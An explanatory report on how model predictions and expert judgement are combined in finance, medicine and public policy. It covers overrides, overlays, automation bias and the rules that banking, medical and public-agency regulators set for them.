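# Combining Algorithmic and Expert Decisions in Finance, Medicine and Public Policy

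## What it means to combine a model with an expert

Professionals in banks, hospitals and public agencies often have a model's prediction available when they make decisions about people. A model here is a formula or computer program that turns recorded facts into a probability, a score or an alert. It might estimate the risk that a borrower will default or that a child will come to harm, or detect disease on a scan. The professional also assesses the case and sometimes disagrees with the prediction.

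In an invented example, a baker asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. The bank's model puts her chance of default at 18%, mostly because of four months of weak sales last year, and the bank lends only below 12%. The loan officer knows that roadworks closed the bakery's street for those four months and that it has since reopened, but the application form has no place to record this.

A radiologist can face the same problem with a scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large hospital system that installed a program to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the program flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. After studying the region, the radiologist may conclude that there is no clot.

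*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in a report, the tool uses administrative records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later place the child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. It converts both to a scale of 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score. If any child's placement score reaches 18, the label "mandatory screen-in" appears. A screener may still disagree and think an investigation is pointless, perhaps because another has just ended.

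When a model and an expert both judge a case, the arrangement is the rule that sets what information each sees, who decides and who may change the result. An override occurs when an authorised person departs from the model's recommendation in a single case. The radiologist can dismiss the alert without anyone's approval, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the call, and the loan officer's powers depend on the bank.

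### The main arrangements

Most arrangements in use are versions or mixtures of these six:

- The expert decides after seeing the output. A radiologist reads a scan with the alert on her screen and writes whatever diagnosis she thinks right.
- The model's output stands unless someone overrides it. A bank's system approves every application above a set score, and an officer may step in to stop one.
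- The expert adjusts the output. A credit analyst moves a company's rating down one notch from where the model put it after a talk with the managers.
- A rule fixed in advance sends each case to the model, to the expert or to both, which is delegation. A hospital lets the model clear the scans with the lowest predicted risk and sends the rest to radiologists.
- Model and expert judge separately, and a third party settles differences. A radiologist and a model each read the same mammogram, and a second radiologist arbitrates when the readings conflict.
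- Someone averages the two judgements. The analyst puts the chance of default at 10%, the model's figure is 20%, and the bank works with 15%.

Experts can also adjust a model's output for many cases at once. If a bank's managers expect a recession that its loan-loss model does not reflect, they may add a sum to the expected losses of the whole portfolio. This is called an overlay. Unlike an override, it is made without reviewing individual borrowers.

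The difference between deciding with the model's output in view and overriding the model's default matters most when the expert is busy. A scan has no diagnosis until the radiologist reads it, but the model's answer on an application takes effect even if the officer never looks at it. Allegheny County uses both arrangements. Below a placement score of 18, the screener decides with the score in view. At 18 or above, an investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor agrees to drop it.

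Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol are well-known advocates of delegation in radiology. In an editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America, they argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists (RSNA, 2025). One version sorts scans by complexity and clarity, so that AI handles some, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

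### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, on whether a trained person or a formula makes better forecasts from the same facts. He called a forecast "clinical" if a specialist made it by informal judgement, and "statistical" if it came from a table or equation that would give anyone the same answer.

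*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, which concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected a violation. The point count was right 86% of the time for forecasts of success and 51% for forecasts of a violation. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", an option the point count lacked.

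Meehl kept collecting such comparisons for decades, with much the same results. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found the formula about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. By Recht's account of the same data, the formula and the clinicians came within about five percentage points of each other in 48% of the 136 predictions, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. Close results were therefore about as common as a clear advantage for the formula. Even when the results are close, the formula is faster, since adding up points takes less time than a psychiatrist's interview.

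Meehl had set narrow terms for the contest. The question needed a short list of possible answers, both sides worked from the same data, and only the average over many cases counted. He thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. On those terms, Recht argues, the formula wins almost by definition. Put everyone with the same recorded facts into one group, and let q be the share of them who default. A forecaster gives the group a probability p and takes a penalty of (p − y)² for each person, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. (This is the Brier score, a common measure for forecasts; lower is better.) The average penalty works out at

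q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is the same for every p, and the second is zero only when p equals q, the rate in the group. An expert who adjusts that rate on a hunch, without further information, therefore does worse on average. The proof assumes that the old rate holds for new people. Recht acknowledges that it often does not, because populations change, and some medical risk assessments stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years.

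The bakery case fails the condition about equal data, and Meehl gave an example of how this can happen. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will cut the forecast to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90%. The broken leg and the roadworks are both private information, meaning relevant facts that the expert has and the model lacks. Lenders call private information that is hard to codify "soft information", such as a loan officer's impression that an owner knows her trade. In medicine, private information is often routine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested a chest X-ray model trained only on images, while radiologists normally also have the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results.

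We can use the same arithmetic to measure how much such facts improve a forecast. Suppose 100 applicants have the same recorded facts and 20 of them will default. Any formula limited to those facts must give all 100 the same forecast. The best is 20%, with an average penalty of 0.16. If an officer can narrow the 20 defaulters down to a group of 50, she can forecast 40% for that group and zero for the others, which lowers the average penalty to 0.12.

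Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice "broken legs", decisive facts that a statistical table leaves out. He wanted to count how often they were right when they claimed to have seen one, and to ignore them if their record was worse than the table's: "always the actuary will have the final word". A loan officer who sees a broken leg in every third application will soon do worse than the model. Keeping that count is difficult in lending because nobody observes whether a refused borrower would have repaid, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

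### Augmentation and synergy

Meehl compared the formula with the clinician. Institutions that use both also need to know how the pair performs, which takes two comparisons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert alone is right in 70% of cases, a model alone in 80%, and the expert with the model in 77%. Augmentation means that the pair performs better than the expert alone, and here it is +7 percentage points. Synergy means that the pair performs better than either of them alone, and here it is −3 points because the pair does worse than the model. A hospital that published only the +7 would appear to have succeeded, although it would have made fewer mistakes by using the model alone.

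In practice, synergy can be positive or negative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that gave crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which gives an augmentation of +14 and a synergy of −4. In naming birds from photographs, the people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel result is more typical, since their meta-analysis found augmentation but no synergy on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern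 for generative AI.

Negative synergy is not always a reason to remove the expert. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the relevant comparison is augmentation. The synergy figure then shows how much accuracy the institution loses by keeping a person in charge.

### Measures beside accuracy

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. If one scan in ten shows a clot, a program that never raises an alert is 90% accurate but misses every clot. More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated properly, while a false alarm exposes a healthy patient to blood thinners and the risk of bleeding. Agarwal and colleagues include these harms in their model of the radiologist's choice, in which she should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed clot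 is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. A radiologist and the designer of an alert can therefore agree on the probability of a clot but disagree on what to do because they weigh the two mistakes differently, and some overrides happen for this reason.

A model's effect on workload is separate from its effect on accuracy. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patient mortality did not change. That would be a gain even if diagnosis did not improve, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the program caused it. An expert who redoes the model's work saves no time. In the interviews for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration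 in Healthcare* (2024), an intensive-care doctor said of a tool that would check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays that they "would still always look".

The doctor gave accountability as the reason, saying "I'm putting my license on the line for this". Whoever signs a decision must answer for it to a patient, a regulator or a court, and someone who will be blamed for the model's mistakes has reason to check it, however accurate it is. Responsibility can also be shared, as in Allegheny County, where a supervisor must approve a decision to close a high-scoring call.

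Equal treatment can also conflict with other goals. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that decisions based only on the Allegheny tool's score would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change existing disparities. These findings are compatible because the first compares screeners' decisions with the score alone, while the second compares the county before and after it adopted the tool. Overrides can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of pretrial detention in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

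### Automation bias and automation neglect

When an expert sees a model's output before deciding, her decision depends heavily on how much weight she gives that output. Automation bias is giving the output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation neglect is giving it less.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that lung-clot programs flag 88% of scans with a clot and correctly pass 86% of scans without one. An alert is therefore about 6.3 times as likely on a scan with a clot as on one without (88% against 14%). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a clot at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before seeing the alert. Multiplying those odds by 6.3 gives a probability of about 61%. She would show automation neglect if she moved only to 35%, and automation bias if she jumped to 90%. This calculation assumes that the alert adds evidence independent of her own. In practice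 both come from the same scan, so the right answer is probably somewhat below 61%, and few people could work it out at their desks.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call errors of omission and errors of commission. A radiologist who skims a scan because no alert came up, and misses a clot, makes an error of omission. A doctor who treats a healthy patient because of a false alert, despite available evidence that the alert was wrong, makes an error of commission. Earlier experiments suggest that people over-rely on automation more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer for the decision.

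One cause of neglect is algorithm aversion, a general distrust of models that often sets in after people see a model make a mistake. But an expert may also underweight a model because nobody has told her how accurate it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer by looking. Most work on aversion concerns forecasts of sales or of people's behaviour, where even the best model is often visibly wrong. Lending and child protection resemble these forecasting tasks, while radiology is closer to the tasks used to study automation bias.

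Override rates alone cannot show which of the two errors is occurring. Radiologists rejected 30% of the lung-clot program's alerts in its first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from earlier patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right, or they may equally have begun checking less carefully. To tell which, someone would have to find out how many of the alerts they accepted were false.

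## Written rules for judgement in banking

Some regulators expect banks to record why each override happened and how the loan later performed, because nobody can tell from override rates alone whether staff were right. These regulators are concerned first with the bank's solvency, since a bank that underestimates its borrowers' risk holds too little money against losses. Separate laws cover fairness to borrowers.

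Besides overrides, judgement enters when developers choose a model's data and assumptions, and when managers add overlays.

### The American guidance

SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it with technical changes in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). The regulators assumed that users of almost any model would sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. They told banks to evaluate users' reasons for doing this and to "track and analyze override performance".

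They treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. If staff override it often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Suppose loan officers keep approving applicants the model rejected, like the baker whose street was closed, and those applicants keep repaying. The bank should then add a question about temporary closures to its form, so that the model can use information only the officers had before.

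In the 2011 text, the regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. An officer whose bonus depends on lending volume, for example, will look hard for mistakes in the refusals and leave the approvals alone. Each of her overrides may have a good reason, but together they will make the bank's lending riskier if she never looks for mistakes in the approvals. The regulators advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well.

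On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not contain the word "override". A bank can still track overrides as part of its general monitoring, but the agencies no longer ask for this by name. They still regard it as good practice to document the qualitative judgements behind a model's design. Where a design relies heavily on expert judgement, they recommend comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes to assess that judgement. They mention overlays twice, once as a possible remedy for a model that no longer performs as expected and once in connection with models bought from vendors.

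They also narrowed the definition of a model. The old definition included methods whose inputs came entirely from expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. The new one covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic. A sheet on which an officer scores a company's management from 1 to 5 and adds up the points probably no longer counts as a model.

The guidance is also aimed at fewer banks. The FDIC had generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets, whereas the agencies now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion. Smaller banks may still find it relevant if they have unusually heavy exposure to model risk. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe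 practices. An examiner who finds that a bank keeps no record of overrides would have to show that this led to such a breach or practice.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the controls to each bank's own governance. Other AI models remain covered. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request would gather comments before any rules were made.

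### Overrides of credit grades in the EU

European rules on overrides are more detailed, partly because a bank's capital depends on the result. With their supervisor's permission, banks in the EU may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These models estimate the probability of default (PD) and often the loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The bank then sorts borrowers into grades. A better grade usually means the bank must hold less capital, so a favourable override saves it money even if the override is wrong.

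Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, a bank that uses a statistical model must complement it with human judgement and oversight to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses. Article 172 requires the bank to document the situations in which staff may override the model's inputs or outputs. To address conflicts of interest, Article 173, *Integrity of assignment process* (2013), requires that grades for loans to companies, financial institutions and governments be completed or approved by someone who does not directly benefit from the decision to lend.

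The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, set out more detailed rules in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). Under these, an analyst may use judgement to answer a qualitative question in the model, change another input, or change the resulting grade. One acceptable reason for a change is the rating of a related company. For example, a subsidiary with weak accounts may deserve a better grade if its parent is strong and likely to support it.

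For each override, the bank should record the size of the change, the reason, the date, who made it and who approved it. Where possible, staff should pick the reason from a fixed list so that different kinds of override are easier to compare. The bank should also set a maximum override rate for each model and act when staff exceed it.

The EBA tells banks to limit overrides that lower the estimated risk, but sets no limit on the scale of those that raise it. If the baker's bank graded her with such a model, the officer who knew that the street had reopened would need an override of the limited kind. If the officer had instead known that the street was about to close, she could have raised the estimated risk as far as she thought right. This rule protects the bank's capital, but makes its estimates less accurate wherever good news is as reliable as bad news.

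Banks must then regularly analyse how loans with an override perform, and must also compare the model's performance before and after staff changed its outputs. These checks are similar to the count that Meehl wanted to keep of clinicians' "broken legs". The Central Bank of Bahrain similarly requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately.

Suppose analysts move 100 companies from a grade with a 2% probability of default to one with 5%, and move another 100 from 5% to 2%. A year later, five companies in each group have defaulted, so the analysts were right to downgrade the first group but wrong to upgrade the second. Under the penalty score from the previous section, their gain on the first group cancels their loss on the second, so a test on all 200 companies would find that the overrides made no difference. The bank would learn more by testing downgrades and upgrades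 separately.

Even then, it might learn little in a year. If the true default rate in the first group were 2%, as the model had forecast, five or more defaults would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. That assumes the companies fail independently, but in a recession they tend to fail together. A bank with few defaults therefore needs many years of overrides to learn much about its analysts, some of whom will have left by then.

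If the tests show that overrides significantly reduce the model's predictive power, the EBA requires the bank to correct how its staff use them. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model. As in the old American guidance, the EBA expects a bank to build recurring corrections into the model where it can. This would leave the analyst mainly with the facts that are too rare or too hard to codify.

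### Overlays on expected loan losses

Banks also have to estimate losses for their published accounts. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard in force since 2018, they must set money aside for expected losses before any borrower defaults. Suppose a bank has lent €2.5 billion to companies with an average probability of default of 2%, and expects to lose 40% of each loan that defaults. Its model gives an expected loss of €20 million (€2.5 billion × 2% × 40%).

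Now energy prices jump, and the managers worry about the manufacturers that owe €500m of the total. The model has no data on a comparable shock. The managers judge that these companies' probability of default has risen from 2% to 4.5%, which adds €5m to the expected loss (€500m × 2.5% × 40%). They book this as an overlay, which brings the total expected loss to €25m, 20% of it from the overlay.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 51 of them in November 2022 how they provided for such new risks, and repeated the exercise a year later. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on performing loans (those not in default). In the invented example, an overlay of that share would raise the €5m to about €6.7m. The ECB saw no downward trend in overlays, although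 many people had expected them to shrink after the pandemic as new data came in. The audit firm Forvis Mazars later reviewed the 2025 annual reports of 26 large banking groups, and its *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* found that overlays were continuing to decline on average. Its sample differed from the ECB's, so the two results do not give a single trend.

The ECB accepts overlays as the best available method where data are scarce. It thinks that forcing a new risk into a statistical model without enough data damages the model, and that ignoring the risk is even worse. It also objects to the common shortcut of using a forecast of national income to account for all new risks. A trade war might ruin exporters while other companies prosper and national income stays flat. The bank's total losses would still rise, because the exporters would default and the prosperous companies would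 repay no more than they owe.

The ECB's approval of overlays depends on the method, however. Banks differed widely in how much they relied on overlays. The ECB attributed this partly to differences in their models and risks, and partly to some banks being unable to substantiate their methods or relying too much on purely subjective estimates. In the example, a manager could also have chosen €5m as a round number, without calculating it.

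Under IFRS 9, a bank provides for the next twelve months' expected losses on a healthy loan, and for expected losses over the loan's whole life once its risk has risen significantly. Managers who believe that the manufacturers' risk has more than doubled should therefore consider moving those loans into the second category. The ECB also found that many banks used such information to calculate expected losses but ignored it when they classified the loans, which made their provisions too low.

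The ECB's most troubling finding is that, among the 51 banks at the end of 2023, those whose profits before provisions were higher relative to their loans also had larger overlays. Modelled provisions showed no such relationship. One explanation is earnings management, in which a bank sets aside extra money in a good year and releases it in a bad one to make its reported profits look steadier. Riskier lending could also explain high profits and high provisions together, but then modelled provisions should have risen with profits too. The comparison covers a single date, so it does not show any bank building up an overlay and later releasing it. The ECB concluded that banks could use overlays to manage earnings, but did not take this as an argument against overlays in general.

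### When a credit score is itself a decision

The rules described so far protect banks against bad estimates, but a consumer who has been refused a loan has an interest in knowing why and having someone reconsider. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lenders could argue that the article did not apply to them as long as an employee made the final decision.

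The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

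The judges read the word "decision" broadly and held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The judges still had to decide whether the score affected OQ significantly, and they relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. They concluded that a score falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

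They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Treating the score as the decision places the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

Such a score is now unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The safeguards include at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

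An employee's signature therefore gives a lender little protection if the employee almost always follows the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement made no difference, because bank staff followed the scores in nearly all credit decisions. That goes further than the finding the judges relied on, which concerned only low scores. The judges did not define "strongly" numerically or specify how thorough a review must be.

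The test depends on how much the score determines the outcome, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone reviewed the case. An officer who studies every file and finds the score right 99 times in 100 produces almost the same pattern of refusals as one who never opens a file. A lender could reduce its legal risk by having officers depart from the score more often, but this would make its lending less accurate on average unless the officers know something the score leaves out. The EU's AI Act will add a separate duty of human oversight for credit scoring.

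### What a complete record leaves open

A bank that follows all these rules can prove who changed a grade, why, and with whose approval, but it will still find it hard to show that the change was right. Because of selective labels, it can identify officers who are too generous from its records much more easily than those who are too strict.

The override may also change the outcome it was meant to predict. A company that the analyst downgrades may get a smaller credit line or more frequent visits from its banker. If it survives, the analyst may have been too pessimistic, or the extra attention may have saved it.

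Overlays are harder still to judge, because each one concerns a single event. An overlay of €5m is the right size for a one-in-ten chance of losing €50m, but it will look unnecessary if the loss doesn't happen and far too small if it does.

Banks that apply the EBA's tests collect evidence on whether their analysts improve on the model. In its paragraphs on overrides, the EBA tells banks to act on the results but does not tell them to publish them, so outsiders mostly have to rely on researchers who persuade a lender to give them access to its files.

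## Written rules in medicine and public agencies

Bank supervisors in the EU expect banks to check whether overrides improve on the model. Written rules in hospitals, courts and welfare agencies mostly specify who must review a case before a decision takes effect. They less often require anyone to measure how much the review improves the decision.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening programmes had a procedure for settling disagreements between two readers long before one of them could be a computer program. In Britain and much of Europe, two trained readers examine each woman's mammogram, and each records whether she should return to routine screening or be recalled for further tests. If they agree, the clinic follows their decision. If they disagree, some clinics use arbitration, in which a third reader decides, and others use consensus, in which readers discuss the images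 until they agree.

The rule for settling disagreements between two readers affects how many women a clinic recalls and how many cancers it finds. Suppose that 1,000 women attend, eight of them with cancer, and that each reader working alone would recall 45 women and find six of the cancers. The readers agree on 25 recalls, which include five cancers. Each would also recall 20 women whom the other would not, and one woman in each group of 20 has cancer. If one reader's vote were enough, the clinic would recall 65 women and find seven cancers. If both votes were required, it would recall 25 and find five. If an arbitrator reviewed the 40 disputed cases and recalled 12 of the women, including the two with cancer, the clinic would recall 37 women and find seven cancers. That is one more cancer than a single reader would find, with eight fewer recalls.

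*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers and led to fewer recalls. The computer aids of that time, which marked suspicious spots for a single reader, increased recalls without clearly increasing the number of cancers found.

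Arbitration cannot catch a cancer that both readers miss, however, such as the eighth one in the example, because the arbitrator never sees it. The procedure works best when the readers make different mistakes, so letting the second reader see the first one's opinion, as some centres do, weakens it. It also takes two specialists to read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. An AI model could save some of that work by replacing one reader, or by choosing which mammograms need two, as in the Swedish MASAI trial. If the model replaces a reader, the result will still depend on the arbitrator, because one who always sides with the human reader would discard every cancer that only the model had found.

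### Decision-support software and the FDA

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

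- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

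Software must meet all four conditions to avoid device regulation, so the lung-clot program from the first section would be a device no matter how well it explained its alerts, because it analyses scans. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation, but the FDA intends to regulate it if it predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

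To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built it, whose data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should identify missing or corrupted data. Suppose software recommends an antibiotic based partly on recent hospital stays, and shows that it has no record of any. A doctor who knows that the patient left hospital last week can see why the recommendation may be wrong.

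The FDA does not accept that anyone can independently review a recommendation in an emergency, citing the effect of time pressure on automation bias. The agency has moved this limit from the third condition, where it was in the 2022 guidance, to the fourth. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the practical approach remains the same, and the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The agency has relaxed other expectations. As Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains, a summary of the software's method is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

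The guidance is not binding. Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may have to clear it first. The clinician's review therefore partly replaces the regulator's. However, the fourth condition concerns whether the software is intended to make that review possible. Developers may sometimes need to test whether users understand the information, but the FDA does not ask them to prove that clinicians catch wrong recommendations.

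### Who may refuse care

American insurers often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment, a step called prior authorisation. A model can compare a request with the insurer's criteria in seconds, and the insurer saves money when it refuses a request. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect in January 2025. In *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, Yoo and Harned interpret the law as covering reviews before, during and after treatment.

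California also requires an AI tool to take account of the patient's medical history and the circumstances her doctor describes, and forbids it to rely "solely on a group dataset", as the law firm Proskauer (2024) explains. Without the word "solely", the rule would seem to ban any statistical prediction, since all of them draw on data about other patients. A tool that estimated how long a patient needs in a rehabilitation clinic from her age and diagnosis alone would probably break the rule, while one that also used her own records might comply.

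Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, started a pilot with a similar division of labour on 1 January 2026. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible.

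Suppose a company's model would approve 850 of 1,000 requests and refuse 150. The clinician has to review only the 150. If 60 of them meet Medicare's criteria, she can approve them, but nobody has to check the 850 for unjustified treatments. This protects patients against wrongful refusals but allows some wasteful spending.

The clinician's employer, however, earns a percentage of the savings from its reviews. CMS tries to offset this incentive by auditing decisions and paying inaccurate companies less. It also withholds payment for any refusal that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, with the company bearing the cost, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. If a patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company avoids the penalty for a lost appeal, so protection depends on the audits.

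*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from January to March in which CMS itself confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters show that CMS doubted some denials even though the rules required a clinician to review each one, but they do not show how many were wrong. *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee voted in June to bar federal funds for the pilot. A month later, the Senate rejected the Democrats' attempt to end it, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

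### The Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, introduced in 2013. It uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It does not require an interview, and it leaves out race, income and employment.

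The points are public, and anyone can add them up by hand. Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for theft. He already has a pending charge and one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and he missed a court hearing last year.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
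| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

The assessment also shows a warning about violent crime if he scores at least four points on a separate count. The pending charge and the conviction give him two, so the warning does not appear.

Local officials draw up the grid that converts the scores into a recommendation. The grid assigns each combination of scores a level of supervision, such as release with no conditions or release with regular meetings with a court officer. Two counties may make different recommendations for the same young man because their officials differ in how they weigh the risk of a missed hearing against the burden on the defendant.

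The judge sees the scores and the recommendation, hears the lawyers and may decide otherwise. If the defence lawyer proves that the man missed his hearing because he was in hospital, that fact is one of Meehl's broken legs. Without the missed hearing, his scores would be 3 and 4. But the judge may also reject the recommendation because of a hunch about the man's manner in court. New Jersey, which has used the assessment throughout the state since 2017, requires judges to explain in writing when their release orders depart from its recommendation. Researchers have run a randomised trial of the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin.

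### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Nobody could calculate an Allegheny score by hand. According to an April 2024 summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the first version of the score came from an analysis of nearly 77,000 referrals between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of administrative data available for each.

When someone reports a concern about a child, a screener records the allegation, checks the names against county databases and adds any other relevant members of the household. The tool then produces a score from 1 to 20. The county has dropped the prediction of repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, such as a hostile neighbour reporting the same family many times. The tool now predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is an imperfect measure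 of danger, since it depends partly on how readily caseworkers and judges remove children.

The county has also replaced the "mandatory screen-in" label of the early years. By April 2024, the rules were as follows:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default.
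- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is not to investigate.
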